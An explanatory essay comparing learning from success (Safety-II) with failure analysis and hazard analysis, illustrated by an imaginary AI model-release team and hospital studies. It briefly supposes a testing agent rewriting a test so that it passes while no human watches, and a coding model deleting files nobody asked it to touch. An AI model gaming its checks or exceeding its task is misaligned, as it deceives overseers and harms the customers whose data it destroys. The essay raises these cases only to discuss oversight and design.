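# Should AI safety learn from success instead of, or alongside, failure?

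## What do learning from success and failure analysis mean?

Safety management is the work an organisation does to keep its operations from harming people. It took shape in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and other industries where one accident can kill many people, and most of its familiar methods start from something that went wrong. Failure analysis means investigating accidents, incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to find out how they happened and what to change. Over the past two decades, a group of safety researchers has urged organisations to study the rest of their work too. Learning from success means studying ordinary operation, notable successes or recoveries to find out what kept things safe. Ordinary operation includes any work or running of a system that ends without a recorded incident, even if it was unsafe and harm was avoided only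 by luck.

Companies that build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide how to divide their effort between learning from success and analyzing failure. This section uses an imaginary team at such a company to explain the vocabulary. The team is releasing a new version of a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or a coding assistant. Under its written procedure, an engineer runs a suite of safety tests, and a colleague who did not run them reviews the results and signs. One customer in a hundred then gets the new version, and if a day passes without trouble, everyone gets it.

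### Safety-I and Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, an industrial safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, named the two outlooks Safety-I and Safety-II. He and his co-authors describe them in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper for EUROCONTROL, which manages Europe's air traffic network. Safety-I defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. Organisations that hold this view "find and fix" problems by looking for failures, tracing their causes, then removing the causes or putting up barriers. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel also describes it as a system's ability to succeed under varying conditions.

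If one release in 10,000 fails, 9,999 do not, so raising one number lowers the other, but Hollnagel objects that the failure gets nearly all the attention. Regulators demand reports on it, and specialists have models, methods and databases for it, while hardly anyone has the job of looking at the other 9,999. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) make the same case in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a version of the white paper for health care, where they put the failure rate among hospital patients much higher, between a few percent and 10 percent depending on the method of counting. They add that, under the Safety-I definition, a hospital with perfect safety has no adverse outcomes to measure, so its safety staff cannot show that their work achieved anything.

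In Hollnagel's account of Safety-I, staff are mainly a hazard because they are the most variable component in the system, and success and failure happen in different ways. In Safety-II, the system copes only because of its staff, and success and failure both result from the same everyday adjustments. So if a release team ships a faulty model, a Safety-II investigator first asks how releases usually go well, and then how this one differed. Some engineers deny that Safety-I describes anything their profession does.

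Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, a field that studies how organisations keep working under disturbance. According to Hollnagel's *Safety-II in Practice* (2018), the first noted use of the term "resilience engineering" was in a presentation David Woods made to NASA in 2000, after a series of accidents in space exploration, and experts first met to discuss the field in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. EUROCONTROL defines a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning before, during or after a change or disturbance, so that it keeps running.

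*Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks* (Deutsch, Van and Mossburg, 2022) lists four capacities that such a system needs: to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. For the release team, responding is withdrawing a bad version quickly. Monitoring is watching error rates and complaints during the trial day. Anticipating might be noticing that customers are about to connect the model to their email, which no test covers. Learning is taking lessons from each release, and Deutsch and her co-authors mean the good releases as much as the bad. The four capacities depend on one another, since a team that has learned nothing will not know what to monitor.

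### Work-as-imagined, work-as-done and adaptation

Work-as-imagined is the task as managers and designers picture it and as procedures describe it, while work-as-done is how people actually carry it out. In their white papers, Hollnagel and his co-authors trace the habit of confusing the two to Frederick Taylor's scientific management of the early twentieth century, which broke factory jobs into timed steps and prescribed the best way to do each. If work can be fully prescribed, safety is a matter of making people follow the prescription. They think most modern work cannot be, because conditions change faster than anyone can describe them.

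The release team's procedure leaves out much of what the team does. Two of the safety tests fail at random, and the engineers know which two and run them again. The raw results are unreadable, so somebody started writing a one-page summary, and the reviewer signs that instead. One engineer stays late on release nights to read a sample of the model's conversations, because she once saw something odd there. Each of these habits is an adaptation, a change that a person or an AI system makes to its way of working to cope with circumstances. EUROCONTROL's glossary describes such adjustments as approximate. People make them because time and information are short, and for the same reason they are never exact, though good enough under most conditions. Rerunning the two erratic tests keeps releases moving, but it may one day let a real fault through. This is roughly what Hollnagel means when he says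 that success and failure have a common source.

Interviews will not reveal all of this. NHS England's *Observations* (2022), a guide for health service staff, warns that what people say they do can differ from what they do, because nobody monitors the details of their own practice.

In an AI organisation, staff adapt, and so do AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In the white papers, technology is the rigid part of a system, with little or no variability in its performance, and people are the flexible part that makes up for it. That division fits a radar set better than it fits an AI agent. Suppose the team has handed its testing to an agent, and one test will not start. The agent may change a setting, try another route, or rewrite the test so that it passes. Work-as-done now includes what the agent did, possibly with no human watching. Whether its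 workarounds deserve the trust that Hollnagel places in an experienced nurse's is a separate question.

### The steps of a root cause analysis

The most common form of failure analysis in hospitals is the root cause analysis. *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) dates its spread in American health care to 1997, when the body that accredits hospitals began requiring one after serious incidents. An expert panel wrote the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a detailed guide to the method, because older versions had produced uneven results. The guide's steps apply to software fairly easily.

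Suppose that two days after a full release, the new model, working as a coding assistant, deletes files that customers never asked it to touch. The team first withdraws the version to prevent further harm and preserves the logs. Within 72 hours, one designated person scores the event on a grid of severity against probability, and the score determines whether a full review follows. The review team has four to six members, including someone who knows the subject, someone who knows the review method, and at least one person unfamiliar with the process under review. The team interviews the engineers who ran the release but does not include them as members, since they may feel guilty or steer the review away from their own part.

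The panel then draws the event as a timeline, marks the gaps in what it knows, and fills them from interviews, documents and a site visit. It compares what happened with what should have happened and asks why each deviation occurred. For example, it might ask why a reviewer signed a summary that omitted a failed test. The panel does not accept "human error" as a root cause, reasoning that if one well-trained person slipped in these conditions, another will. It also expects several contributing factors and dislikes the phrase "root cause" because it suggests there is only one.

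The last and most important step is to set corrective actions. The panel ranks an action higher the less it relies on people remembering to do the right thing. A release tool that blocks a release while any test result is missing would rank as strong, and a reminder email or a training session would rank as weak. Each action gets one named owner, a date and a measure of whether it was carried out or whether it worked. The whole review should take 30 to 45 days.

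A plain root cause analysis compares what happened with what should have happened, generally using the written procedure as the standard, so investigators can come away thinking that the procedure describes normal releases. *Application of Safety-II Principles* (Venkatesan, Helak and Sousane, 2024) proposes keeping the method but also asking what normally happens, where that departs from the written procedure, and what went well on the day.

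### The steps of a study of ordinary work

Investigators can study ordinary work without waiting for an event. They pick a process, here the team's next few releases, and watch it. NHS England describes two ways to do this. An observer can shadow one person through a routine and record each task and interaction, or stay in one place and count what people do there. Aviation has a mature version, the line operations safety audit. According to Aero Crew News' *Data mining the operation*, a nearly silent observer joins a randomly assigned flight and records the threats and errors that arise and how the crew responds, on the understanding that nobody will use the notes to discipline a pilot. Without that promise, crews would follow the manual while being watched instead of flying as they usually do.

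Interviews follow observation, because an observer can see that an engineer reran a test but not why. *What do you do when you build safety?*, a guide for the Norwegian oil industry by Rosness, Haavik and Tinmannsvik, draws on interviews and observation aboard a drilling rig. At an American hospital system, two people who co-wrote *Application of Safety-II Principles* run three-hour group sessions in which 15 to 20 people from different disciplines discuss how a process works, what goes well in it and what could be better. An incident may prompt a session, but it doesn't have to.

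To turn their notes into something usable, the investigators can use Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method. The analyst lists the functions in a process (running tests, summarising, reviewing, releasing to a few customers, watching), describes how each one varies in practice, and works out how variation in one affects the next. If the tests finish late and the reviewer goes home at six, some reviews will be hurried. The analyst then decides which variation to reduce and which to encourage. The release team might start its tests earlier and make the late-night reading of conversations a scheduled job that continues after the engineer leaves.

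The method has drawbacks. NHS England lists observation as labour-intensive and as a snapshot that may not generalise. The method also has no natural stopping point, whereas a root cause analysis has one event to explain.

### Three things under one name

People who recommend learning from success use the term for at least three different activities. The one just described, observing uneventful work, is closest to Hollnagel's argument, since he wants organisations to choose what to study by how often it happens.

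A review of notable successes starts from an unusually good outcome. Venkatesan and her co-authors report that New York's public hospitals run a "success cause analysis", which applies the steps of a root cause analysis to a favourable result. The University of Pennsylvania asked operating-theatre staff to name one safe act from their daily practice. They said the exercise had changed how they worked and improved their ability to deliver safe care. Such reports are useful, but they are not outcome evidence, meaning evidence that a safety practice changed the amount of harm. Such a review also selects its cases by result, so it may credit a habit for what was really good luck.

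One way to learn from success is to ask what worked in a near miss or a recovery, when an event almost went badly. Suppose the late-night engineer spots the file deletions during the trial day and stops the release. A failure analyst asks how a faulty model got past the tests. Someone learning from success asks how she noticed, why she felt free to stop the release, and whether anyone else would have. The same meeting should cover both. The National Patient Safety Foundation's definition of a near miss includes escapes by chance as well as by timely intervention, but we can learn what worked only from the interventions. The panel cites estimates that near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they precede, so there are plenty to study. Some near misses are also precursors, lesser events that would have to happen before a larger failure could.

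Observing uneventful work often reveals hazards, although it sounds the most purely positive of these methods. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss if other conditions are met, and ordinary days contain many, such as the reviewer signing a summary in place of the results. NHS England suggests that observers count the hazards they identify. Klinect (2003) quotes a manager at Continental Airlines who compared the airline's 1996 and 2000 audits partly by how many approaches missed the criteria for a stable landing, and presumably nearly all those flights landed without incident. The British offshore industry's toolkit, Step Change in Safety's *Learning from Normal Work*, offers a way to find the precursors of incidents when nothing has gone wrong. Observing uneventful work is therefore partly a search for failures that have not happened yet. It differs from failure analysis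 because it starts from work without incident and considers that a workaround may be what keeps the process working.

### Three candidate answers

One view is that learning from success should replace failure analysis in AI safety. Few people defend this outright, and it appears more in phrases than in programmes. The 2015 white paper calls for looking at what goes right "instead of conducting investigations after the event", though in the same sentence it asks for only "some resources" to do so.

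A much more common answer is that learning from success and learning from failure complement each other. Both white papers say this explicitly and recommend combining them. Deutsch and colleagues would let the setting decide, with firm protocols where best practice is settled and resources are stable, and more room for judgement where they are not. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* proposes adding the analysis of routine flights while hazard identification remains essential. This general agreement is little help to a team deciding how to use ten free hours a week.

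The remaining answer is that learning from success matters less than hazard analysis, which means working out, before any loss, how hazards could arise and how to prevent them. The best-known advocate of this view is Leveson (2020, *Safety III*), an aerospace engineer at MIT who co-edited a volume on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006. She holds that Safety-I is a straw man and that a few parts of Safety-II may be useful in limited ways, but that as a programme Safety-II is "a giant step backward", above all if it draws resources from methods that work better. She argues that safety must be built into the whole system and that operators' adaptability cannot supply it. On this view, the release team would work out, before shipping any version, how the model could destroy a customer's files, and design its permissions to prevent that.

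These answers differ most over the catastrophic tail, the very rare, irreversible outcomes severe enough to dominate the total risk. EUROCONTROL advises safety managers to choose events for study by frequency rather than severity, while a hazard analyst starts from unacceptable losses and works backwards.

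## Why study work that goes well, and what do critics say?

### The argument from everyday work

In 2012 the world's airlines flew 37.5 million flights and had 75 accidents, 15 of them fatal. That is one accident for every 500,000 flights. Hollnagel and his co-authors quote these figures in the EUROCONTROL white paper because they think safety managers put nearly all their effort into the accidents and hardly look at the other flights.

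The count alone proves little, because if every uneventful flight were alike, an investigator who had studied one would learn nothing from a million more. The authors therefore also argue that ordinary events are worth studying because they are small and frequent, which makes it easier to see how they come about and to change them without large side effects. They concede that preventing a large accident saves more money than preventing a small one, but they doubt that an accident teaches more because it is more severe.

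Their central premise is that good and bad outcomes come from the same everyday adaptations. Suppose an air traffic controller clips his phrases when the sector is busy. Pilots understand him thousands of times, and then one mishears. An investigator who blames the clipped phrases has found a cause, but clipping phrases is also how the controller keeps traffic moving. The authors call it a "safe bet" that whatever went wrong today went right many times before and will go right many times again. They exclude major disasters, which is a large exclusion because a disaster may need a combination of events that has never occurred before.

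The white paper also gives a more ambitious version of this premise. It argues that in complicated systems, some bad outcomes come from brief conditions that leave no trace, so investigators can only infer the causes and cannot remove them. It says that controlling such conditions requires understanding how the work normally runs. A reader can doubt this and still accept the modest version, which requires only that the same habits occur in both good and bad work.

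Studying only work that goes badly will mislead if the same practices also appear in work that goes well. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, argues this in *The normal work of creating reliability*, an April 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity. Engineers change how they work under pressure, and their adaptations usually succeed. Hochstein compares studying adaptations only in incidents, and then trying to prevent them, to studying lottery winners to learn how to win. The winners may share habits, but far more losers, whom nobody studies, have the same habits. Statisticians call this mistake selecting on the outcome.

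### A shortcut in a thousand releases

Suppose the imaginary release team has shipped 1,000 versions of its model, and 10 caused incidents. In 9 of those 10, the reviewer had signed the one-page summary without opening the raw test results. After reviewing the incidents, the team would naturally want to ban this shortcut.

Whether a ban would help depends on the 990 releases that nobody reviewed.

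| Uneventful releases that used the shortcut | Incident rate with the shortcut | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 891 of 990 | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| 99 of 990 | 9 of 108 (8.3%) | 1 of 892 (0.11%) |
| 980 of 990 | 9 of 989 (0.9%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) |

If reviewers took the shortcut in 891 of the uneventful releases, they took it in 900 releases overall, and 9 of those caused an incident. Of the 100 releases where the reviewer read everything, one caused an incident. The risk is 1 percent either way. The shortcut appears in nine of the ten incidents only because reviewers take it in nine out of ten releases, so a ban would take more of the reviewers' time without preventing any incidents.

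If reviewers took the shortcut in only 99 of the uneventful releases, the risk is 8.3 percent with it and about 0.11 percent without it, roughly 74 times lower. In that case, banning it looks like an excellent idea. If they took it in 980, releases with the shortcut had about a tenth of the risk of those without it, which could happen if the summary revealed problems that reviewers missed in the raw output. The incident reviews are identical in all three cases.

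Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, shows which number is missing:

P(incident, given the shortcut) = P(shortcut, given an incident) × P(incident) ÷ P(shortcut)

The first term on the right, 0.9, comes from the incident reviews, and the second, 0.01, from the team's release log. The divisor is the share of all releases that used the shortcut, which the team can find only by looking at ordinary operation. It is 0.9 in the top row of the table and 0.108 in the row below. As a rule of thumb, a habit is associated with higher risk only if it is more common in the incidents than in the uneventful work.

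A team that studied only its successes would have the same problem. Suppose it watched the uneventful releases, found the shortcut in 891 of 990, and concluded that signing the summary was sound practice. If 9 of the 10 incidents also involved the shortcut, the incident rate is the same with or without it. If only 1 of the 10 did, the rate is 1 in 892 with the shortcut and 9 in 108 without, so the team should make everybody use the summary. The team couldn't tell which was true from the uneventful releases alone. The selection argument therefore supports adding a record of ordinary work to the record of incidents, but not dropping the incidents.

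The team can collect the extra record with little work by checking how the reviewer signed each release in a random sample of 50 uneventful ones. It should find about 45 shortcuts in the first case and about 5 in the second, a large enough difference to tell the two cases apart.

The comparison has weak points, though, starting with its small sample of ten incidents. If one incident in the top row changed, so that 8 of the 10 used the shortcut instead of 9, the rates would be 0.9 percent with it and 2 percent without, and a neutral shortcut would look protective. Reviewers may also sign the summary mostly on late nights, when tired engineers make more mistakes anyway. The shortcut would then be a sign of the danger, and banning it would not remove the danger. Some of the 990 may contain faults that nobody has noticed yet. The count also doesn't show how signing a summary lets a fault through,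 so someone would have to examine an incident in detail to find out.

### How much does Hollnagel claim?

The EUROCONTROL white paper makes a modest case for combining Safety-I with Safety-II. Hollnagel and his co-authors write that most adverse events are fairly simple, or can safely be treated as simple, so the familiar methods are enough. They propose Safety-II for the growing number of cases where those methods fail. They also want organisations to stay alert to failure, partly to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits one's beliefs. They consider finding out which adjustments make work go well "at least as important" as finding the causes of accidents.

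Hollnagel went further in *The Scope of Resilience Engineering*, the prologue to *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, a book published before the white paper. He calls an understanding of a system's normal functioning "the necessary and sufficient basis for understanding how it fails", but a sentence earlier he calls it equally important to study what goes right and what goes wrong. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if understanding normal functioning is sufficient, studying failures is at most a convenience.

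The claim that studying successful work is necessary holds up fairly well, because the release team cannot interpret its nine incidents without knowing what its reviewers normally do. The claim that it is sufficient does not, at least if that means a record of uneventful work is enough, because the 891 shortcuts could reflect either a harmless habit or a protective one.

A more charitable reading is that anyone who fully understands how a system works can deduce how it will fail, as an engineer who knows the strength of a beam can calculate the load that will break it. I doubt the claim holds even on this reading, because engineers know the strength of beams only because people have broken many of them. A complete understanding might be enough to predict failure, but Hollnagel himself denies that anyone can understand a modern organisation that well. The white paper calls today's systems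 "intractable", meaning that they change before anyone can finish describing them, so every description is incomplete.

Hollnagel still made the bold claim in his 2014 book, where, as Leveson quotes it, he ranks making things go right above keeping them from going wrong. The white paper also contains bold claims, including the prediction that any solution based on Safety-I thinking alone will make things worse. His critics are therefore responding to claims he did make, although several of their objections don't apply to the modest claim.

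### Does Safety-I describe anyone?

Leveson bases her charge that Safety-I is a straw man on her own career. By 2020 she had worked in safety engineering for 40 years and had helped to write the accident reports on the space shuttle Columbia, the Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. She writes that Hollnagel's description matches nothing she has seen, except perhaps at a few organisations with the crudest safety programmes. She also thinks that he confuses preventing injuries to workers with designing safe aircraft or reactors, and that the two fields have little in common.

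In a 2026 version of the argument written for health care, Leveson writes that hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before they sterilise instruments. She also writes that engineers do not regard people mainly as a hazard, and that they keep humans in systems such as aircraft because humans can deal with what the designers did not expect. Airlines would like to fly with a single pilot to save money and because pilots are scarce, she writes, but the American aviation regulator is resisting for safety reasons.

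Hollnagel's own definition partly answers Leveson. The EUROCONTROL white paper describes Safety-I as responding when something happens "or is categorised as an unacceptable risk", and it counts risk assessment and the search for hazards as Safety-I activities. That would include sterilising instruments before an outbreak. But the white paper also labels Safety-I "reactive" and Safety-II "proactive". Looking for hazards in advance is hardly reactive, so Leveson seems to me to be right about the label.

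Cooper (2020), a workplace safety specialist, also questions how new Safety-II is in *The Emperor has no clothes*. He criticises it together with two neighbouring movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, under the name "New View". He points out that analysts have compared prescribed work with actual work since the 1960s, in job analysis, task analysis and the design of training. Apart from Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, he finds no new tools in any of the three movements. Cooper quotes Hollnagel as calling Safety-II a new perspective rather than a new discipline or practice, and notes that this makes the idea harder to test. If a company adopts the perspective, keeps using the old tools and then has fewer injuries, nobody can tell whether the perspective or the tools reduced them.

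These objections are about history and credit. The release team could accept them all and still not know how its reviewers approved the 990 uneventful releases. Hochstein, writing in Surfing Complexity, knew of no technology company whose reliability staff study work that goes well.

### More can go right while more goes wrong

Leveson next objects to the definition of Safety-II. Hollnagel treats having more things go right as the same change as having fewer things go wrong. Leveson's counterexample is a chemical plant. If "going right" means meeting the daily production quota and "going wrong" means releasing toxic chemicals, the plant can do more of both. Similarly, a hospital that cuts its staff and makes a larger profit has had something go right, but its patients are probably less safe.

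If "going right" means "ending without an incident", the two rates add up to 100 percent. The slogan is then true by definition, because a lower rate of incidents is the same thing as a higher rate of releases without one. The number of incidents and the number of uneventful releases can still rise together. If the release team doubles its output to 2,000 versions and keeps its 1 percent incident rate, its uneventful releases go from 990 to 1,980 and its incidents from 10 to 20.

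The white paper uses a broader meaning, in which things go right when everyday work "achieves its stated purposes", and it counts as an advantage that an investment in safety becomes an investment in productivity. Leveson's objection is strongest here, because a manager who adopts that definition can report an improvement in safety because the team is shipping more.

It also weakens the white paper's proposal that safety staff with no accidents to count should count successes instead. In 2012, there were 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights, so 99.9998 percent of flights went well. Halving the accidents would have raised that figure to 99.9999 percent. That change is too small to guide a safety programme, and anyone who wanted to know whether safety was improving would go back to counting accidents.

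Cooper writes that attending to the 99.9 percent of work that succeeds still leaves one failure in a thousand. He cites W. Edwards Deming, the American authority on quality control, who pointed out that a 99.9 percent success rate would mean two unsafe landings a day at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Cooper also calculates that 99.9 percent safety would have meant 125,000 deaths among the roughly 125 million Americans at work in 2019, whereas 5,333 died of injuries on the job. He takes the difference as a sign of what attention to failure can achieve.

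The first half of this argument is sound, and it is a good reason not to relax at 99.9 percent. The second half doesn't follow. Cooper's arithmetic doesn't show whether accident investigation, better machines, regulation or a shift towards office work brought the real death rate down to about 1 in 23,000. Hollnagel also doesn't propose 99.9 percent as a target. His figure of 9,999 in 10,000 describes a system that already works fairly well.

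Cooper is more persuasive on measurement. Australian builders have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to track what a firm does to manage safety, and he reports that researchers have rarely found a reliable link between these scores and actual harm. He concludes that firms still need to count injuries and incidents, whatever else they measure. Some of the people he criticises do want to stop counting, and he names Sidney Dekker, the founder of Safety Differently, as one of them. But the white paper says that most existing methods can stay in use, so his objection applies only to its bolder passages.

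### What uneventful work teaches the people who do it

Leveson thinks that learning from success is dangerous as well as weak. She writes that most major accidents come from the overconfidence that follows success. People skip a step to save time, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that it was unnecessary. They now believe the risk is lower, though it hasn't changed, and it may then rise because people who feel safe take more chances. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The flaw had been in the design all along, and the operators' behaviour had changed over time.

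She also draws on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. He argued that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the limit of safe behaviour and discover where it is only by crossing it. A crew that crosses it without an accident wrongly learns that what it did was safe.

All of this argues strongly against treating an uneventful record as proof that the work was safe, but less strongly against examining uneventful work. A worker who skips a step and an observer who records that she skipped it learn from the same event in different ways. The drift that Rasmussen described is visible only in work that has not yet gone wrong, and investigators who wait for the accident see only where it ended. Hollnagel and his co-authors also advise staying alert to failure and warn against drifting towards the most optimistic outlook, though they give no procedure for resisting that optimism.

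Leveson also makes the most direct objection to Safety-II as a way of investigating accidents. She has taken part in many accident investigations and cannot imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they knew that before the accident. For example, they already know that drivers normally brake in time, and need to find out why a particular driver did not.

This is reasonable for car brakes, but one of Leveson's own cases is evidence against it. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation, and the patient came to harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had never mattered. This operation was a new type that required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse before surgery did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not state whose job it was to give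 it, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. The hospital investigated with Leveson's methods only after the third occurrence.

Much of the explanation here is that leaving out the drug was normal practice and had a good record. An observer of those conversations a month earlier would have seen the gap, which supports Hollnagel. But the observer would have thought nothing of it unless somebody had already worked out that the new operation made the drug essential. This supports Leveson, and it is why she would not start by observing normal work.

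### Starting from the loss

In a hazard analysis, as Leveson describes it, stakeholders first decide which losses they will not accept. Engineers then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses and, assuming bad conditions, write out the scenarios that could cause each one. For example, if the hazard is a car that cannot stop in time, they consider the car going 100 miles an hour on a wet road.

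Then they change the design, in a strict order of preference. The best option is to make the hazard impossible. Hospital staff sometimes connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medication or oxygen, and manufacturers can prevent this by giving each kind of tube a different connector, so that the wrong ones do not fit. The next best option is to make the hazard rarer, with rules and training about tubes. The third is to limit the damage, by detecting a wrong connection and undoing it before the patient suffers. The safest designs usually combine prevention with a way to undo mistakes, but they are more expensive and slower to use than universal connectors.

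For the release team, the loss might be customers permanently losing their files. The scenarios would include a test that misses the fault, a reviewer who signs a summary that omits it, and a trial day on which few customers have any files connected. An engineer might then remove the model's ability to delete files and let it only move them to a bin that keeps them for 30 days. Reviewers may go on signing summaries, and a faulty version will occasionally get through, but customers can recover their files. The team could make this change without waiting for nine incidents or estimating how common the shortcut is.

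Investigating accidents is only a small part of this programme. Leveson thinks that waiting for accidents and fixing their causes one by one is a poor way to improve safety, though she calls investigation important for revealing false assumptions in the design. If people keep making the same mistake with a procedure that was supposed to prevent it, the designers had the wrong idea of how people behave. Her extension of the method, which she calls Safety-III, uses a broader theory of causes than older hazard analysis, which looks for chains of failures. Leveson looks at how the parts of a system control and inform one another, because she thinks an accident can happen even when no single part has failed.

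She allows for adaptation but makes it depend on design. People can rescue a system only if they can see that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to act on it, and have some means of acting. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the basement that held the electrical equipment they needed, and their instruments had lost power. More flexibility would not have made up for the location of the equipment.

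The EUROCONTROL white paper says that nobody can manage safety "by imposing constraints on normal work". Leveson offers the locked cockpit door as a counterexample. It constrains pilots, and in the Germanwings crash a co-pilot used it to lock out his captain and fly into a mountain, yet she thinks the lock prevents more harm than it causes. Cooper cites deep-sea fishing, where skippers who decide everything themselves go on fishing in worse and worse conditions, and where the rate of fatal incidents halved once formal safety structures were in place. The fishing figures compare rules with no rules, so they don't test whether studying success works, but they do count against the white paper's broad claim about constraints. The white paper ends with a weaker position, managing variability "rather than just constraining it", which few engineers would dispute.

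Hazard analysis covers only the scenarios that somebody thinks of. Leveson acknowledges this, saying that she has never met an engineer who believed everything can be foreseen, and that the profession calls what it misses "unknown unknowns". The scenarios also rest on assumptions about how people will use the system, which may be wrong from the first day or become wrong later. Her programme therefore includes continuous checks on operations, with audits and extensive data collection, to see whether the assumptions still hold. In practice, this means studying ordinary operation. She and Hollnagel agree on more of the work than their language suggests, but she would have observers arrive with a list of assumptions to test, while he would have them arrive with an open question about how the job gets done. Testing a list takes less time, but an open question is more likely to turn up something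 that nobody had thought to list.

Her evidence that hazard analysis works comes mainly from comparing industries. She writes that organisations with low accident rates use these practices, while the least successful field, workplace safety, has concentrated on the behaviour of workers. This is an odd argument in a paper so suspicious of learning from success, since it starts with what the best performers do. She does compare them with poor performers, as the shortcut example shows is necessary. But commercial aviation and building sites also differ in their budgets, regulators and workers, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of hazard analysis.

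### Severity and cost

The shortcut example treats every incident as equally serious. Suppose one of the nine incidents with the shortcut permanently destroyed customers' files, while the single incident without it only slowed work for an afternoon. The incident rate would still be 1 percent with or without the shortcut, but no sensible team would call the shortcut neutral.

In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) finds that writers on Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III address risk only to a limited degree, and he uses ideas from contemporary risk science to fill the gap. His criticism applies with some force to the white paper's advice to choose events for study by how often they happen instead of how severe they are. That advice is reasonable for finding lessons easily, but as a rule for dividing up a safety budget it neglects the need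 to prevent rare, severe events.

People who protect power grids and water supplies have had a similar argument about whether managing resilience adds anything to managing risk. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, report opinions ranging from "nothing new" to "compulsory". They regard the two as complementary. Risk management deals with specific, foreseeable threats, and resilience management prepares a system to cope with disruptions that nobody predicted. That is a decent defence of studying adaptation, since an organisation cannot write a procedure for something it has not foreseen. It also suggests concentrating on cases where people coped with the unexpected, which are far fewer than all the cases that went well.

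Leveson's worry about resources applies as much to learning from success alongside failure as to learning from it instead, since even a combined programme takes time and attention from other methods. Cooper, citing earlier research, adds that analysing what goes right takes longer than analysing what goes wrong, and that people agree more easily on what counts as a failure than on what counts as a success. Hollnagel and his co-authors answer that time spent understanding everyday work is worthwhile because the work improves even in years when there would have been no accident to prevent, but they give no figures. In 2020, Cooper could find no published study showing that this approach reduced injuries, so a manager who moved hours from hazard analysis to watching ordinary work that year had to guess at the benefit.

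## Has learning from success reduced harm where it has been tried?

Hospitals routinely count deaths, infections and cardiac arrests, so they are a good place to look for outcome evidence. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviews publications from 2000 to February 2023 on such tools for health care staff. The team searched eight databases, found 5,298 records, read 126 articles in full and kept 22, which describe 16 different tools. Five of the 22 describe a tool and give advice on using it but contain no data. The other 17 report studies from seven rich countries. None of the 22 concerns primary care.

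Most of the researchers asked staff what they thought. At a French children's hospital, 88 percent of those who answered agreed that stress in emergencies had fallen, though none of the changes measured there was statistically significant. In a Dutch surgical department, 61 percent agreed that a new kind of meeting covering successful operations as well as complications made them reflect on their own decisions. These opinions matter to managers who want to keep their nurses, but staff can like a scheme that doesn't help patients.

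Birkeli and colleagues list three objective measures in the studies they reviewed: cardiac arrests, antibiotic use, and the number of reported incidents that had no effect on a patient. The last is a poor guide to harm because it rises when staff report more. That leaves two studies. There may be others, because the reviewers left out 26 articles on methods covered by earlier reviews, including Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method and positive deviance, the study of exceptionally good performers. But in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) wrote that effective examples of Safety-II in practice "seem scarce", and that researchers who use Hollnagel's method often struggle to show that the process they studied improved.

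### Cardiac arrests in a Scottish unit

The more dramatic of the two results comes from the acute medical unit at Wishaw General Hospital in Scotland. Cardiac arrests often follow 8 to 12 hours of decline in a patient's pulse, breathing and oxygen level, so a ward that notices and responds can prevent some of them. McGregor (2017) reports that the unit had 4.3 arrests per 1,000 patients who left or died between October 2014 and February 2016, and 1.1 from March to December 2016. That is a fall of 74 percent. The table in Birkeli and colleagues' review gives the earlier rate as 4.3 per 100, which would make the fall 97 percent.

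The project included a scheme called "Save of the Month", in which the team picked a patient whose care had gone very well, put the anonymous story up in the staff room, and discussed the case. Staff said it made them proud of the care they gave. The team later changed the discussions so that staff named the main reasons the care had worked and suggested how to make them more common.

Birkeli and colleagues call McGregor one of two "high quality" studies that found a positive effect. McGregor had no control group, but their appraisal tool has separate criteria for each type of study, so a before-and-after comparison can score well without one.

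He also had several other changes under way. The team first read patients' notes and found that the sign of decline staff most often missed was hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. They then watched how the ward worked. Doctors and nurses wrote each patient's target oxygen level in any of four places, but the support workers who took the readings looked at only one of them, a chart. The team moved every target to that chart, and the detection of hypoxia rose from 60 to 90 percent. They moved the morning observations from eight o'clock, when staff were busy with washing, meals and medicines, to six, and put up a board outside each room showing when the next set was due. They also wrote a checklist for responding to hypoxia. NHS Education for Scotland's *Reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit (AMU)* gives better recognition of hypoxic patients, and a better response to them, as the project's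 route to fewer arrests.

Any of these changes could have prevented arrests. McGregor's team collected no data on what Save of the Month contributed, though he writes that it was the basis for some of the ideas they tested. The team used failure analysis to choose the problem, observed work-as-done to explain it, and drew some of the remedies from the meetings about good care, so any success should be credited to the combination.

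It is also unclear whether the project worked. The organisation chose the unit because its arrest rate was among the highest. A unit's rate can be that high partly through bad luck, and it will usually fall the next year whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The baseline period also ended about 20 months after the project began, so the two rates are not a true before-and-after comparison.

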